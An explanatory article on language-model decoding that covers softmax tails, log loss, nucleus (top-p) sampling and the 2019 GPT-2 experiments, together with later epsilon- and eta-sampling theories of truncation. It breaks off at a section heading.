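# Nucleus sampling and the training of language models with truncated or sparse distributions

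## How a language model is trained and how it generates text

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For any stretch of text, called the context, it gives every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program uses some rule to pick a token from those probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the process. Nucleus sampling is one such rule. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) as a way to ignore the thousands of improbable tokens to which a model still gives a nonzero probability. Other researchers have since tried to train models that give such tokens a probability of exactly zero.

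### From context to probabilities

The network represents each token of the context as a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers, which add information from earlier tokens to each list. It then uses the last token's list to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Meta's Llama 3.1 has about 128,000.

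Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with logits 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 28.5, gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

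Lowering the logit of c from 0 to −10 reduces its probability to about one in 600,000. Lowering it further makes the probability smaller, but softmax can never output zero because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. The support of a distribution is the set of tokens with more than zero probability, so under softmax the support is always the entire vocabulary. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) lists this as a limitation of softmax.

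At a given step, many tokens each receive little probability, and these tokens are called the tail. Together they can hold a noticeable share of the total. For example, if 50,000 tokens each have a probability of one in five million, their combined probability is 1%.

### What training minimises

The training data is text that people wrote, so the correct next token is known at every position. The log loss at a position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 nats. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network to minimize the average log loss.

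Perplexity puts the average log loss on a more intuitive scale by taking its exponential. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, report a perplexity of 37.5 for GPT-2 on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. This corresponds to an average log loss of 3.62 nats, the same as for a uniform guess among 37.5 tokens.

Log loss is closely tied to a measure of how far apart two distributions are, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write P for the distribution of human text and Q for the model's. Then

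KL(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

This equals the average log loss minus a constant that depends only on the human text (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020, *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*), so lowering one also lowers the other.

The order of P and Q matters. The forward order, KL(P‖Q), averages over human text and becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to anything that people write. The reverse order, KL(Q‖P), averages over the model's own text and becomes infinite if the model ever writes something that people never would. *MixCE* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person grading a model's output does something close to the reverse calculation, since the text comes from the model and the standard from the human. Nobody can train on the reverse order directly, because that would require knowing P, and only samples from P are available.

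Total variation distance is symmetric in P and Q. It is half the sum of the absolute differences |P(x) − Q(x)|, which is also the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event. If a fair coin decides whether a text is drawn from P or Q, an ideal judge who sees the text will identify its source with probability (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the distance. This probability is 1/2 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

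These measures can disagree wildly. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) has an example with three answer options, to which P gives 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 while Q gives 0.60, 0.40 and 0. The total variation distance is 0.05, so the ideal judge would do barely better than chance, at 52.5%. The forward KL divergence is infinite. (The reverse one is about 0.05.)

### Why log loss favours a tail

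Two language models can each misplace 1% of the probability in different ways. One copies the human distribution but gives 1% of its probability to tokens that no person would write in that context. The other gives zero probability to some legitimate tokens that make up 1% of human text and rescales the rest.

| Error | KL(P‖Q), the training measure | KL(Q‖P) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
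| Leaks 1% onto nonsense | 0.01 nats | infinite | 0.01 |
| Drops 1% of legitimate text | infinite | 0.01 nats | 0.01 |

The first figure is −ln 0.99, because every sensible token keeps 99% of its proper probability. The leak therefore adds about 0.01 nats per token to the log loss, which would raise a perplexity of 37.5 to 37.9. The other model's log loss becomes infinite the first time a dropped token appears. Despite this difference in log loss, an ideal judge looking at single tokens would find the two models equally hard to tell from a human.

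Giving unlikely tokens a small share of the probability protects a model from a very large loss when one of them appears, and adds little to its loss otherwise. Suppose that one token in a hundred is a surprise that nothing in the context or the training data pointed to, such as a typo or an odd surname. If the model reserves a share e of its probability for surprises and spreads it evenly over the tokens it did not predict, its average log loss is a constant minus 0.99 · ln(1 − e) minus 0.01 · ln(e), which is smallest when e is exactly 1%. A reserve of 1% is therefore the right size, but the problem is that it is spread over tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them absurd in the context. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes this as hedging and suggests that the practice of training on each document only once encourages it,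 since every update then uses text that is new to the model.

Training also does little to shrink an existing tail. After each observed token, the gradient of the log loss pushes down the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so a token with a probability of one in five million gets a push of only one five-millionth.

Zhang and colleagues note that with unlimited data, unlimited capacity and a perfect optimiser, maximum likelihood would bring the model arbitrarily close to the human distribution. The tail is therefore not inherent to the method. But real data is finite and noisy, and log loss only weakly penalises probability on impossible text. In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023) show the effect by fitting a single bell curve to toy data with two humps. Minimising KL divergence stretches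 the curve over both humps and puts a lot of probability in the gap between them, where there is no data. Minimising total variation distance fits the curve to the main hump and ignores the other.

### What a small tail does to a long passage

If a model puts 1% of its probability on nonsense tokens at each step, this adds only about 0.01 nats per token to its loss, which barely changes perplexity. But generation samples from the distribution at every step, so the chance that a 200-token passage contains no nonsense is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13%. For 1,000 tokens, it is roughly one in 23,000. Reducing the nonsense probability to 0.1% raises these chances to about 82% and 37%.

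The ideal judge also does much better on passages. The total variation distance is 0.01 for single tokens and 0.87 for 200-token passages, on which the judge is right 93% of the time.

The 1% figure is only an illustration. It also rests on treating every stray token as fatal, which is too harsh, since many odd words leave the intended meaning within reach. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that this depends on what counts as success. If the output must match the target text exactly, one wrong token is a failure. If only the meaning must match, generation fails only once the text has taken on a meaning from which the target can no longer be reached.

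A bad token can also harm the text that follows, because it becomes part of the context for every later token. During training the context is always human text, but during generation it includes whatever the model has produced so far. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Hewitt and colleagues give an extreme illustration with a 5-gram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training documents. They mixed in a small uniform probability over all words, so that no word had probability zero. The generated text reads well until a word is drawn from the uniform part. The last four words then form a sequence that never occurred in training, so the model has no counts for it and picks the next word uniformly at random. From there on the output reads like "uncle cowork Carssoild Gareth focused". A neural network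 generalises across similar contexts, so it has much more information to use than a table of counts when a sequence is new.

Arora and colleagues tested whether errors compound in neural models too by having GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia openings of 50 tokens each. They used a copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia as a proxy for the human distribution. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of length, whereas it would have grown in proportion to length if errors did not compound. Perplexity was a poor indicator of this growth because it correlated almost perfectly with the average error on human contexts (0.9997) but only loosely with the error on the model's own contexts (0.40).

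This is decent evidence that errors compound, but poor evidence that the tail causes them to. In the same experiment, always choosing the most likely token, which avoids the tail entirely, produced more excess error (61%) than sampling from the full distribution (39%), and so did nucleus sampling (49%). The experiment measured error against a small GPT-2, which is a weak substitute for a human writer. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge an active debate, including earlier work by Tianxing He and others that found language models able to recover from their own mistakes. The 13% calculation does not assume that errors compound. How much worse the text gets after the first bad token is an empirical question and is less settled.

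### Rules for picking the next token

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. It tends to produce repetitive text. In one of Arora and colleagues' samples, GPT-2 generates the sentence "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" over and over.

Greedy decoding can also miss a continuation that starts with a less likely token but is more probable overall. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial continuations, extending each with every possible token, and retaining the few with the highest total probability. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) note in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* that this works remarkably well for translation, where the input determines most of what the output should say, but produces incoherent and repetitive text in story generation. A more thorough search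 might not help, since even in translation the most probable output under a model is often the empty string.

Plain sampling draws each token with the probability that softmax gives it. This would be enough if the model matched human text perfectly, but a real model doesn't, and plain sampling can pick any token in its low-probability tail.

Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before softmax. In the three-token example, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities from 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 to 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. Low temperatures shrink the tail but never bring any token's probability to zero. They also lower the probability of good alternatives, which makes the text less varied. High temperatures enlarge the tail, sometimes greatly. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the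 Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this at one step of a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B. The number of most likely tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 4 at temperature 1 to 51,845 at temperature 2.

Top-k sampling removes the tail by keeping only the k most likely tokens. It sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and samples from those. Setting probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest is called truncation. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) trained a model on about 300,000 stories from a Reddit forum, used top-k sampling with k = 10 to generate text, and found it much more effective than beam search. They avoided plain sampling because it can introduce very unlikely words, and the model has not seen such mistakes in training. Because k is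 fixed, top-k sampling can keep too few tokens or too many. With k = 10, it excludes most of the suitable words when there are hundreds, but when only one or two make sense, it keeps eight or nine that do not, and rescaling makes those more likely than they were before.

Truncation makes it difficult to evaluate a language model by its perplexity. Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) observe in *Sparse Text Generation* that a single reference word with zero probability makes the perplexity of an entire sample infinite, so researchers generate text from the truncated distribution but report the perplexity of the full one. Hewitt and colleagues distinguish between ranking existing texts and generating new ones. A model used for ranking should give even poor texts some probability, so that they can be compared with worse ones, but a model used for generation doesn't need to give any probability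 to text that nobody wants.

Log loss trains a model for ranking, and truncation then adapts it for writing by cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens at every step of generation. Should decoders keep doing this, or should training produce a model that never learns a tail?

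## Nucleus sampling on GPT-2: the 2019 experiment

Top-k sampling cuts off the tail of the distribution by keeping a fixed number of tokens, although the right number changes from step to step. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, instead keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, a number the user picks, usually 0.9 or more. Holtzman and colleagues compared this rule with others then in use on only one model, GPT-2 Large, so their figures may not hold for other models.

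### The algorithm

At each step the decoder does the following:

1. Compute the probability of every token with softmax.
2. Sort the tokens from most to least likely.
3. Go down the list adding up probabilities, and stop at the first token that brings the total to p or more. The tokens down to that point are the nucleus.
4. Set the probability of every other token to zero, and divide the probabilities in the nucleus by their total.
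5. Draw the next token from the result.

In symbols, let P(x) be the probability of token x in the current context. The nucleus V is the smallest set of tokens for which

S = sum of P(x) over all x in V ≥ p

and the decoder draws the next token from

P′(x) = P(x) / S if x is in V, and 0 otherwise.

Take a vocabulary of four tokens with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, and set p to 0.95.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Running total | After truncation |
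|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.665 |
| b | 1 | 0.237 | 0.881 | 0.245 |
| c | 0 | 0.087 | 0.968 | 0.090 |
| d | −1 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0 |

The first two tokens have a combined probability of only 0.881, so the decoder also keeps the third, which brings the total to 0.968. It therefore discards 3.2% of the probability rather than 5%. With p = 0.8 it would keep two tokens. With p = 0.6 it would keep one, which is greedy decoding, and with p = 1 it would keep all four, which is plain sampling.

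Nucleus sampling has an advantage over top-k sampling with a fixed k when the number of suitable tokens varies between contexts. Suppose that after "In the box she found a" there are 500 suitable nouns with a probability of 0.19% each, 95% in total, while after "The capital of France is" the token "Paris" has 96%. Top-k sampling with k = 40 discards 460 of the 500 nouns and multiplies the probabilities of the other 40 by about 13. In the second context it keeps "Paris" and 39 unsuitable tokens. Raising k to 640 keeps all the nouns, but it also keeps 639 unsuitable tokens in the second context. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps 500 tokens in the first context and one in the second. It never multiplies a probability by more than 1/p, or about 1.05, because the kept tokens' total probability is always at least p.

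A fixed p can also admit too many unlikely tokens. With p = 0.95, if "Paris" had a probability of 94% and the remaining 6% were spread evenly across 50,000 other tokens, the decoder would have to include more than 8,000 of them to reach 95%.

### The set-up

OpenAI trained GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters, on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from the web. Holtzman and colleagues took documents that OpenAI had left out of the training set, gave the model up to 40 tokens from the opening paragraph of each, and let it continue until it ended the document or reached 200 tokens. They analyzed 5,000 such passages for each decoding rule. They used the same model throughout, so any difference between two sets of passages comes from the rule.

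"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" scored generated text on four statistical measures and judged each score by how close it was to the value for human text.

- **Perplexity** is GPT-2 Large's own perplexity on the passage, computed from its full distribution. A low value means that the model finds the text predictable.
- **Self-BLEU** measures how much the passages resemble one another. BLEU is a score for the overlap of short word sequences between a text and some reference texts, and here the references for each passage are all the other passages. They computed it for 1,000 passages against the remaining 4,999. A high value means little variety.
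- **The Zipf coefficient** describes word frequencies. In most large bodies of text, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/r^s. The coefficient is s, and it rises as a text leans more on common words.
- **Repetition** is the share of passages that end in a loop, meaning that some phrase of at least two tokens occurs three or more times in a row at the end.

The last column of the results is HUSE, a score based partly on human ratings, for which 1 is the best value.

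| Decoding rule | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Zipf coefficient | Repetition | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 28.94% | – |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
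| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

### What the statistics show

If GPT-2's distribution were identical to the human one, its samples would have the same perplexity under the model as human text. Instead, its samples have a perplexity of 22.73, compared with 12.38 for human text, a difference of about 0.61 nats per token. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the model drawing too many unlikely tokens, which leave it with contexts from which it has difficulty recovering.

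Greedy decoding and beam search instead produced text that was much too predictable, and much of it repeated in loops. A perplexity of 1.48 means that the typical token had a probability of about 68%. Top-k sampling with k = 40, a common setting at the time, also produced text that was much too predictable.

Nucleus sampling came closest to the human perplexity of 12.38, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Perplexity rises smoothly with p, and the experiment covered values from 0.1 to 0.99995, so some value was bound to land near 12.38. The same is true of k and temperature. Temperature 0.9 gave a perplexity of 10.25 and plain sampling, which is temperature 1, gave 22.73, so some temperature in between must match the human perplexity, but the table doesn't include it.

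A better test is whether the other measures also match human text at the setting where perplexity does. They mostly do for nucleus sampling, and also for top-k sampling with k = 640, which ties with nucleus sampling on Self-BLEU and equals the human figure on repetition. The difference in repetition between the two methods is too small to mean much. Of 5,000 passages, 18 (0.36%) fell into loops under nucleus sampling and 14 (0.28%) under top-k, compared with 3,683 under greedy decoding.

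The main advantage of nucleus sampling over top-k sampling was that its ordinary settings worked. People usually set k to 100 or less, which made the passages too similar to one another, whereas values of p between 0.9 and 1 gave about the human level of variety. Holtzman and colleagues also report that with a high k the probability of the text often varied widely, which they took as a sign of incoherence. This fits the "Paris" example, where a large k is harmful only in contexts with one right answer.

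Plain sampling came closer to the human Zipf coefficient than every truncated method, matching it to two decimal places. Nucleus sampling scored 0.95, a small shift towards common words, as expected from a rule that removes unlikely tokens. The coefficient is a poor guide to quality, though. Beam search scored 0.94, closer to the human value than nucleus sampling, even though more than a quarter of its passages were stuck in loops. Curves with different shapes can also have the same coefficient, and the full plot of word frequencies showed that plain sampling used rare words slightly too often.

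None of these four measures assess whether a passage makes sense. In one published example, the opening sentence reports that young whales have been stranding on the West Australian coast. Beam search repeats a sentence about the number of stranded whales until it reaches the length limit. Plain sampling invents a creature called the "umidauda", apparently a bird. Top-k sampling with k = 640 moves immediately to an unrelated event. The nucleus sample also becomes incoherent, but later. It stays with whales for a few sentences and then seems to confuse them with birds.

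### HUSE: human ratings combined with model probabilities

People can judge the quality of the text, but raters who see one passage at a time cannot notice a lack of variety. A program that copied good sentences from its training data would get excellent ratings. In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) proposed HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), a score that detects both poor quality and a lack of variety.

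HUSE approximates an ideal judge who decides whether a text came from a person or from the model. Such a judge needs only two numbers for each text: its probability under the human distribution and its probability under the model's. The model's probability is easy to compute. Hashimoto and colleagues replaced the human probability with 20 crowdworkers' ratings of how "typical" the text seemed. On sentences from Reddit, the average rating correlated strongly (0.92) with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred.

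Each text, human or generated, becomes a point on a plane, with its average rating on one axis and the model's log-probability per token on the other. A simple classifier predicts whether each text is human or generated from the labels of its nearest neighbours. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate. A score of 1 means that the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means that it is always right. For the ideal judge, twice the error rate would equal 1 minus the total variation distance.

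On a task of writing headlines for news stories, Hashimoto and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the score based on human ratings alone from 0.58 to 0.92, but HUSE, which also uses the model's probabilities, fell from 0.53 to 0.26. Individual headlines were better, but the model had become so unlikely to write many of the real ones that its probabilities made real and generated headlines easier to tell apart.

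Holtzman and colleagues collected ratings for 200 passages per decoding rule, again with 20 raters per passage. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, so the classifier was wrong 48.5% of the time. Top-k sampling scored 0.94 with k = 640 but only 0.19 with k = 40, and plain sampling scored 0.67. The gap between 0.97 and 0.94 is too small to mean much. If there were also 200 human passages for comparison, chance alone would move a score near 1 by about 0.05. The gap between nucleus and plain sampling is 0.30, much larger than chance would explain.

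A low HUSE score can show that a model is far from human text, but a high score cannot certify that it is close, even without the noise, as Hashimoto and colleagues note. The classifier uses only two numbers, the typicality rating and the probability, so it can do worse than the ideal judge but never better. For example, a passage that confuses whales with birds may still get a respectable rating and an ordinary probability.

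### The adjustment behind the HUSE scores

Strictly speaking, the 0.97 is not a score for nucleus sampling. When Holtzman and colleagues first applied HUSE to top-k and nucleus sampling, both scored almost zero, even though people preferred the text these methods produced.

The cause is that truncation gives some words zero probability. In an early draft of the paper, which used the original GPT model and stories from Reddit, Holtzman and colleagues measured how often the next word in human text falls inside the nucleus. For high values of p, the fraction was almost exactly p, so with p = 0.95 about one human word in twenty falls outside the nucleus. If these words occurred independently, only one 200-token human passage in about 28,500 would contain none. The truncated sampler gives every other passage a probability of zero, so a classifier with access to that probability will identify nearly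 all the human texts.

To avoid this, they generated the rated passages from a mixture of 90% truncated distribution and 10% full distribution, which gives every token, and therefore every human passage, a nonzero probability.

The raters therefore read text that still contained some of the tail. With p = 0.95, the full distribution has at most 5% of its probability outside the nucleus, so the mixture has at most 0.5% there. At that rate, up to 63% of 200-token passages would contain at least one token from outside the nucleus. The mixture scored 0.97, while the full distribution, which gives those tokens ten times as much probability, scored 0.67. This suggests that GPT-2's text improved because the tail shrank a lot, and that the tail did not have to be exactly zero.

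HUSE was also working as intended when it gave the original score of nearly zero. It penalises a decoder for leaving out text that people write, and a nucleus sampler cannot produce most of that text. This omission matters little to someone who wants one good continuation, but it is a serious flaw when the goal is a faithful sample of human writing.

### Follow-up comparisons

The table compares decoding rules at settings that produce different amounts of variety, so it doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the setting. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) used the same GPT-2 model to separate the two. It measured variety by entropy, the average log loss of a decoding rule on its own output, and collected more than 38,000 paired ratings of short continuations. Plain sampling produced the most varied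 text and received the worst ratings. At equal entropy, temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling were rated about equally over a wide range. They differed only at low entropy, where nucleus sampling was rated best, top-k second and temperature last. The continuations were just 30 tokens long, so the comparison provides little evidence about longer passages, where an early mistake can affect more of the text that follows.

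Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, likewise found that the three methods performed similarly when judged on both quality and diversity. They attributed this to shared features, such as lowering the entropy of the distribution and keeping the tokens in the same order of probability. Nucleus sampling's advantage over plain sampling is thus well supported for GPT-2, but its advantage over a well-tuned k or temperature is modest.

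All of this concerns open-ended text, where many continuations are acceptable. The benefit disappears in translation and summarisation. In *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, Shaham and Levy (2021) cut off the tail at every step and then searched for the most probable complete output among what remained. This rules out the empty string whenever the end-of-sequence token is in the tail at the first step. But the method's best scores on two translation tasks and one summarisation task were within about 0.2 points of ordinary beam search's.

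### Why human text is not the most probable text

In the 2019 results, the text with the highest probability was bad, even though decoding by maximisation assumes that a good model gives good text a high probability. A more thorough search made the text worse. With 64 or more beams, GPT-2 Large stopped immediately after the prompt and wrote nothing.

The low probability of any long passage largely explains the empty output. A 200-token passage with the perplexity of human text has a probability of less than 10^−218, and one with the perplexity of beam-search output, 1.48, has a probability of about 10^−34. If the model gives the end-of-document token a probability of one in a billion at the first step, the empty continuation is more probable than either passage.

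Holtzman and colleagues plotted the probability of each successive token and saw that human text repeatedly dips from predictable words to unlikely but informative ones, while text from beam search stays highly probable. They conjectured that these dips are an intrinsic property of language. They drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that speakers try to be informative, writing that "people optimize against stating the obvious". They concluded that larger models trained with the same word-by-word objective were unlikely to solve the problem.

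People surely do avoid stating the obvious, but the plots are not evidence of this, because almost any random process would produce similar plots. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of flips is all heads, yet nobody expects to see it. In 100 flips, all heads is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but there are more than 10^28 such sequences. Likewise, human text would fall well short of the maximum probability even if people made no effort to be informative.

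Meister and colleagues proposed a more precise version of the conjecture, that text seems human when its total log loss is close to the average for the distribution it comes from. They had people rate human-written stories and summaries along with ones generated by several decoding rules. Texts within one standard deviation of the model's average got significantly higher ratings than texts outside that range. Nearly all the decoding rules favour probable tokens, so fewer than 5% of the texts were more surprising than the range. The experiment is therefore good evidence that text can be too predictable, but it hardly tests whether text can be too surprising.

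Zhang and colleagues covered a wider range of probabilities. Ratings of their 30-token continuations rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, or a perplexity of about 7, and then fell, which they called the "likelihood trap". Fewer than 0.5% of plain samples are more probable than this, so the trap is a danger for search but hardly for sampling.

The repetition loops have a different explanation, which is that the model wrongly gives repeated text a high probability. Holtzman and colleagues fed GPT-2 the sentence "I don't know" over and over and found that its probability rose with each repetition, as it did for most other phrases they tried. People don't write like this, so a model that had learned the human distribution would give such loops a very low probability. A model that predicts one token at a time can still learn what people avoid, because the product of next-token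 probabilities can represent any distribution over whole texts, though the right one is difficult to learn.

*The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (Eikema, 2024) gives two rival explanations for why the most probable output is so often bad. The first is noise in the training data. When thousands of continuations are acceptable, each has a tiny probability, so a rare but consistent fault, such as a copy of the input, can be more probable than any of them. Noise cannot fully explain the problem, since translation models can give the empty string the highest probability even when the training data contains no empty translations. Eikema hypothesises instead that a model must treat different contexts as similar in order to handle new ones, and so mixes their continuations. Nobody had tested this when Eikema proposed it. Eikema also notes that larger models had not fixed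 the problem by then, as the 2019 conjecture predicted, but that the most probable outputs of grammar-correction models are sensible. A neural model can therefore have a sensible most probable output, at least where the input leaves little choice.

Even if the conjecture is correct, it is a reason to avoid maximisation, which plain sampling already does. GPT-2's plain samples were too surprising, with nearly twice the perplexity of human text. Nucleus sampling trims the bottom of the distribution, whereas a remedy based on people's avoidance of the most predictable word would more naturally trim the top.

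## Two explanations of why cutting the tail helps

Nucleus sampling began as a heuristic that improved GPT-2's text in the 2019 experiment, without a theory of which tokens a decoder should remove. Two later papers supplied theories in which a decoder should keep the tokens a person might write next and remove those that nobody would. Both try to distinguish the two groups using only the model's probabilities. Hewitt and colleagues assume that a model spreads its misplaced probability thinly and evenly over the vocabulary. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, assume only that the model never underestimates any token's probability by too much.

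### A model as a mixture of human text and noise

In a given context, Hewitt and colleagues treat the model's distribution Q as a weighted average of the human distribution P and a smoothing distribution U:

Q(x) = λ · P(x) + (1 − λ) · U(x)

The weight λ varies with the context but never falls below a minimum, which they suggest could be 0.8. U is close to uniform. A uniform distribution over a vocabulary of N tokens would give each token 1/N, and they assume that U gives no token more than (1 + δ)/N, where δ is small.

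The formula idealises the hedging that log loss encourages in GPT-2, since no one deliberately adds noise to that model. It is exact for the smoothed 5-gram model described earlier. Without smoothing, the same 5-gram model wrote locally coherent text, so a decoder that removed every word with a count of zero would have kept the smoothed model from producing nonsense.

If the mixture holds, two rules follow. Take a token that no person would write in this context, so that P(x) = 0. All of its probability comes from the noise:

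Q(x) = (1 − λ) · U(x) ≤ (1 − minimum λ) · (1 + δ) / N

The absolute probability principle says that a decoder should not cut any token whose probability is above a certain limit, because that token must be in the support of P. The limit is about 0.000004 for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, with a minimum λ of 0.8 and a δ near zero.

The relative probability principle needs a further assumption, that a model smooths less when many continuations are possible. Write h for the entropy of a distribution. A choice among n equally likely tokens has an entropy of ln n, so exp(−h) is the probability each token would have if the distribution were flat. Hewitt and colleagues set the weight of the noise, 1 − λ, to N · α · exp(−h) / (1 + δ), where α is a constant, unless this exceeds the maximum already allowed. Multiplying by the largest possible value of U gives

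Q(x) ≤ α · exp(−h) for any x outside the support

A model usually learns a flat distribution, where every token has a low probability, from many examples, as with the words that can follow "The". The paper argues that such a distribution therefore involves less smoothing, though it calls this "probably the most tenuous assumption" in its framework. On this assumption, a decoder should cut only the tokens in a flat distribution that are improbable compared with the rest.

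A decoder can err by cutting tokens that people use or by keeping tokens that they don't. To measure both errors, Hewitt and colleagues take two parts of the total variation distance between P and the truncated distribution Q′:

cost = β₁ · (sum of P(x) over tokens in the support that the decoder cut) + β₂ · (sum of Q′(x) over tokens outside the support that it kept)

The first sum is the share of human text that the decoder can no longer produce, and the second is the decoder's chance of drawing nonsense. The weights β₁ and β₂ depend on which error matters more for the task. The formula leaves out errors in the probabilities of tokens that the decoder rightly keeps, since truncation isn't meant to correct them.

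Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens, and people choose a, b and c as the next token with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and never choose the other seven. If λ is 0.9 and the noise is exactly uniform, the model gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.55, 0.28 and 0.10, and each of the others 0.01.

| Rule | Kept set | True probability lost | Chance of nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | all ten | 0 | 0.070 |
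| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | a, b | 0.10 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | a, b, c and two others | 0 | 0.021 |
| Keep everything above 0.01 | a, b, c | 0 | 0 |

Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would also work in this context, but the correct p would be different in another. The threshold of 0.01 works in every context with this noise, because tokens outside the support always have probability exactly 0.01 and tokens in it always have more.

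### Epsilon- and eta-sampling

By this standard, nucleus sampling cuts too much whenever one token dominates. When a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only "Trump". After "My name", it keeps only "is" and removes "'s", even though "'s" has a probability of 3.2% in the figures of Finlayson and colleagues, about 8,000 times the limit of 0.000004.

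Hewitt and colleagues proposed two replacements. One of them, epsilon-sampling, keeps every token with a probability above a fixed number ε, such as 0.0003. It follows the absolute principle but violates the relative one. With ε at 0.0003, it can keep at most 3,333 tokens, whereas nucleus sampling keeps more than ten thousand after "The".

Eta-sampling lowers the threshold when the distribution is flat:

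threshold = the smaller of ε and √ε · exp(−h)

Here h is the entropy of the model's distribution, since nobody knows the entropy of the human one. If ε is 0.0009, then √ε is 0.03, and the threshold stays at 0.0009 until the entropy exceeds that of a choice among 33 equally likely tokens, after which it falls. With 10,000 equally likely tokens, each has a probability of 0.0001 and the threshold is 0.000003, so eta-sampling keeps them all, while epsilon-sampling, with its threshold fixed at 0.0009, would keep none.

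They compared the rules on GPT-2, using the setting of each that scored highest on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human texts. To test whether the model could escape from a loop under each rule, they took the opening words of 101 Wikipedia biographies, repeated the last three tokens five more times, and counted how often the model kept repeating.

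| Rule | MAUVE, GPT-2 Large | Kept repeating, GPT-2 Large | Kept repeating, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.845 | – | – |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.932 | 47% | 27% |
| Epsilon-sampling | 0.936 | 23% | 11% |
| Eta-sampling | 0.935 | 26% | 12% |

The three truncation rules score almost the same on MAUVE, but they differ clearly on repetition loops, in the direction the absolute principle predicts. Inside a loop, the next repeated token has nearly all the probability, so nucleus sampling removes every token that would break the loop.

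Human raters also preferred eta-sampling. They read the first 35 tokens of a web document and the last 70 tokens of two long continuations by GPT-2 Large, and chose the ending that more plausibly belonged to the same document. They chose eta-sampling 159 times and nucleus sampling 118 times (p = 0.014), and called 17 pairs equal. But the test was not very sensitive, since raters in a smaller study of the same design preferred the real ending to the one from nucleus sampling by only 56 to 43.

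Keeping more tokens is a disadvantage when only one answer is correct. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large a list of countries with their capitals that stopped before the last capital. Nucleus sampling allowed only the right city, while epsilon- and eta-sampling also allowed continuations that broke the pattern. People sometimes name the wrong capital, so a wrong city can belong to the support of human text, and a sampling method that recovers this support can produce false statements.

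### A limit on overestimation

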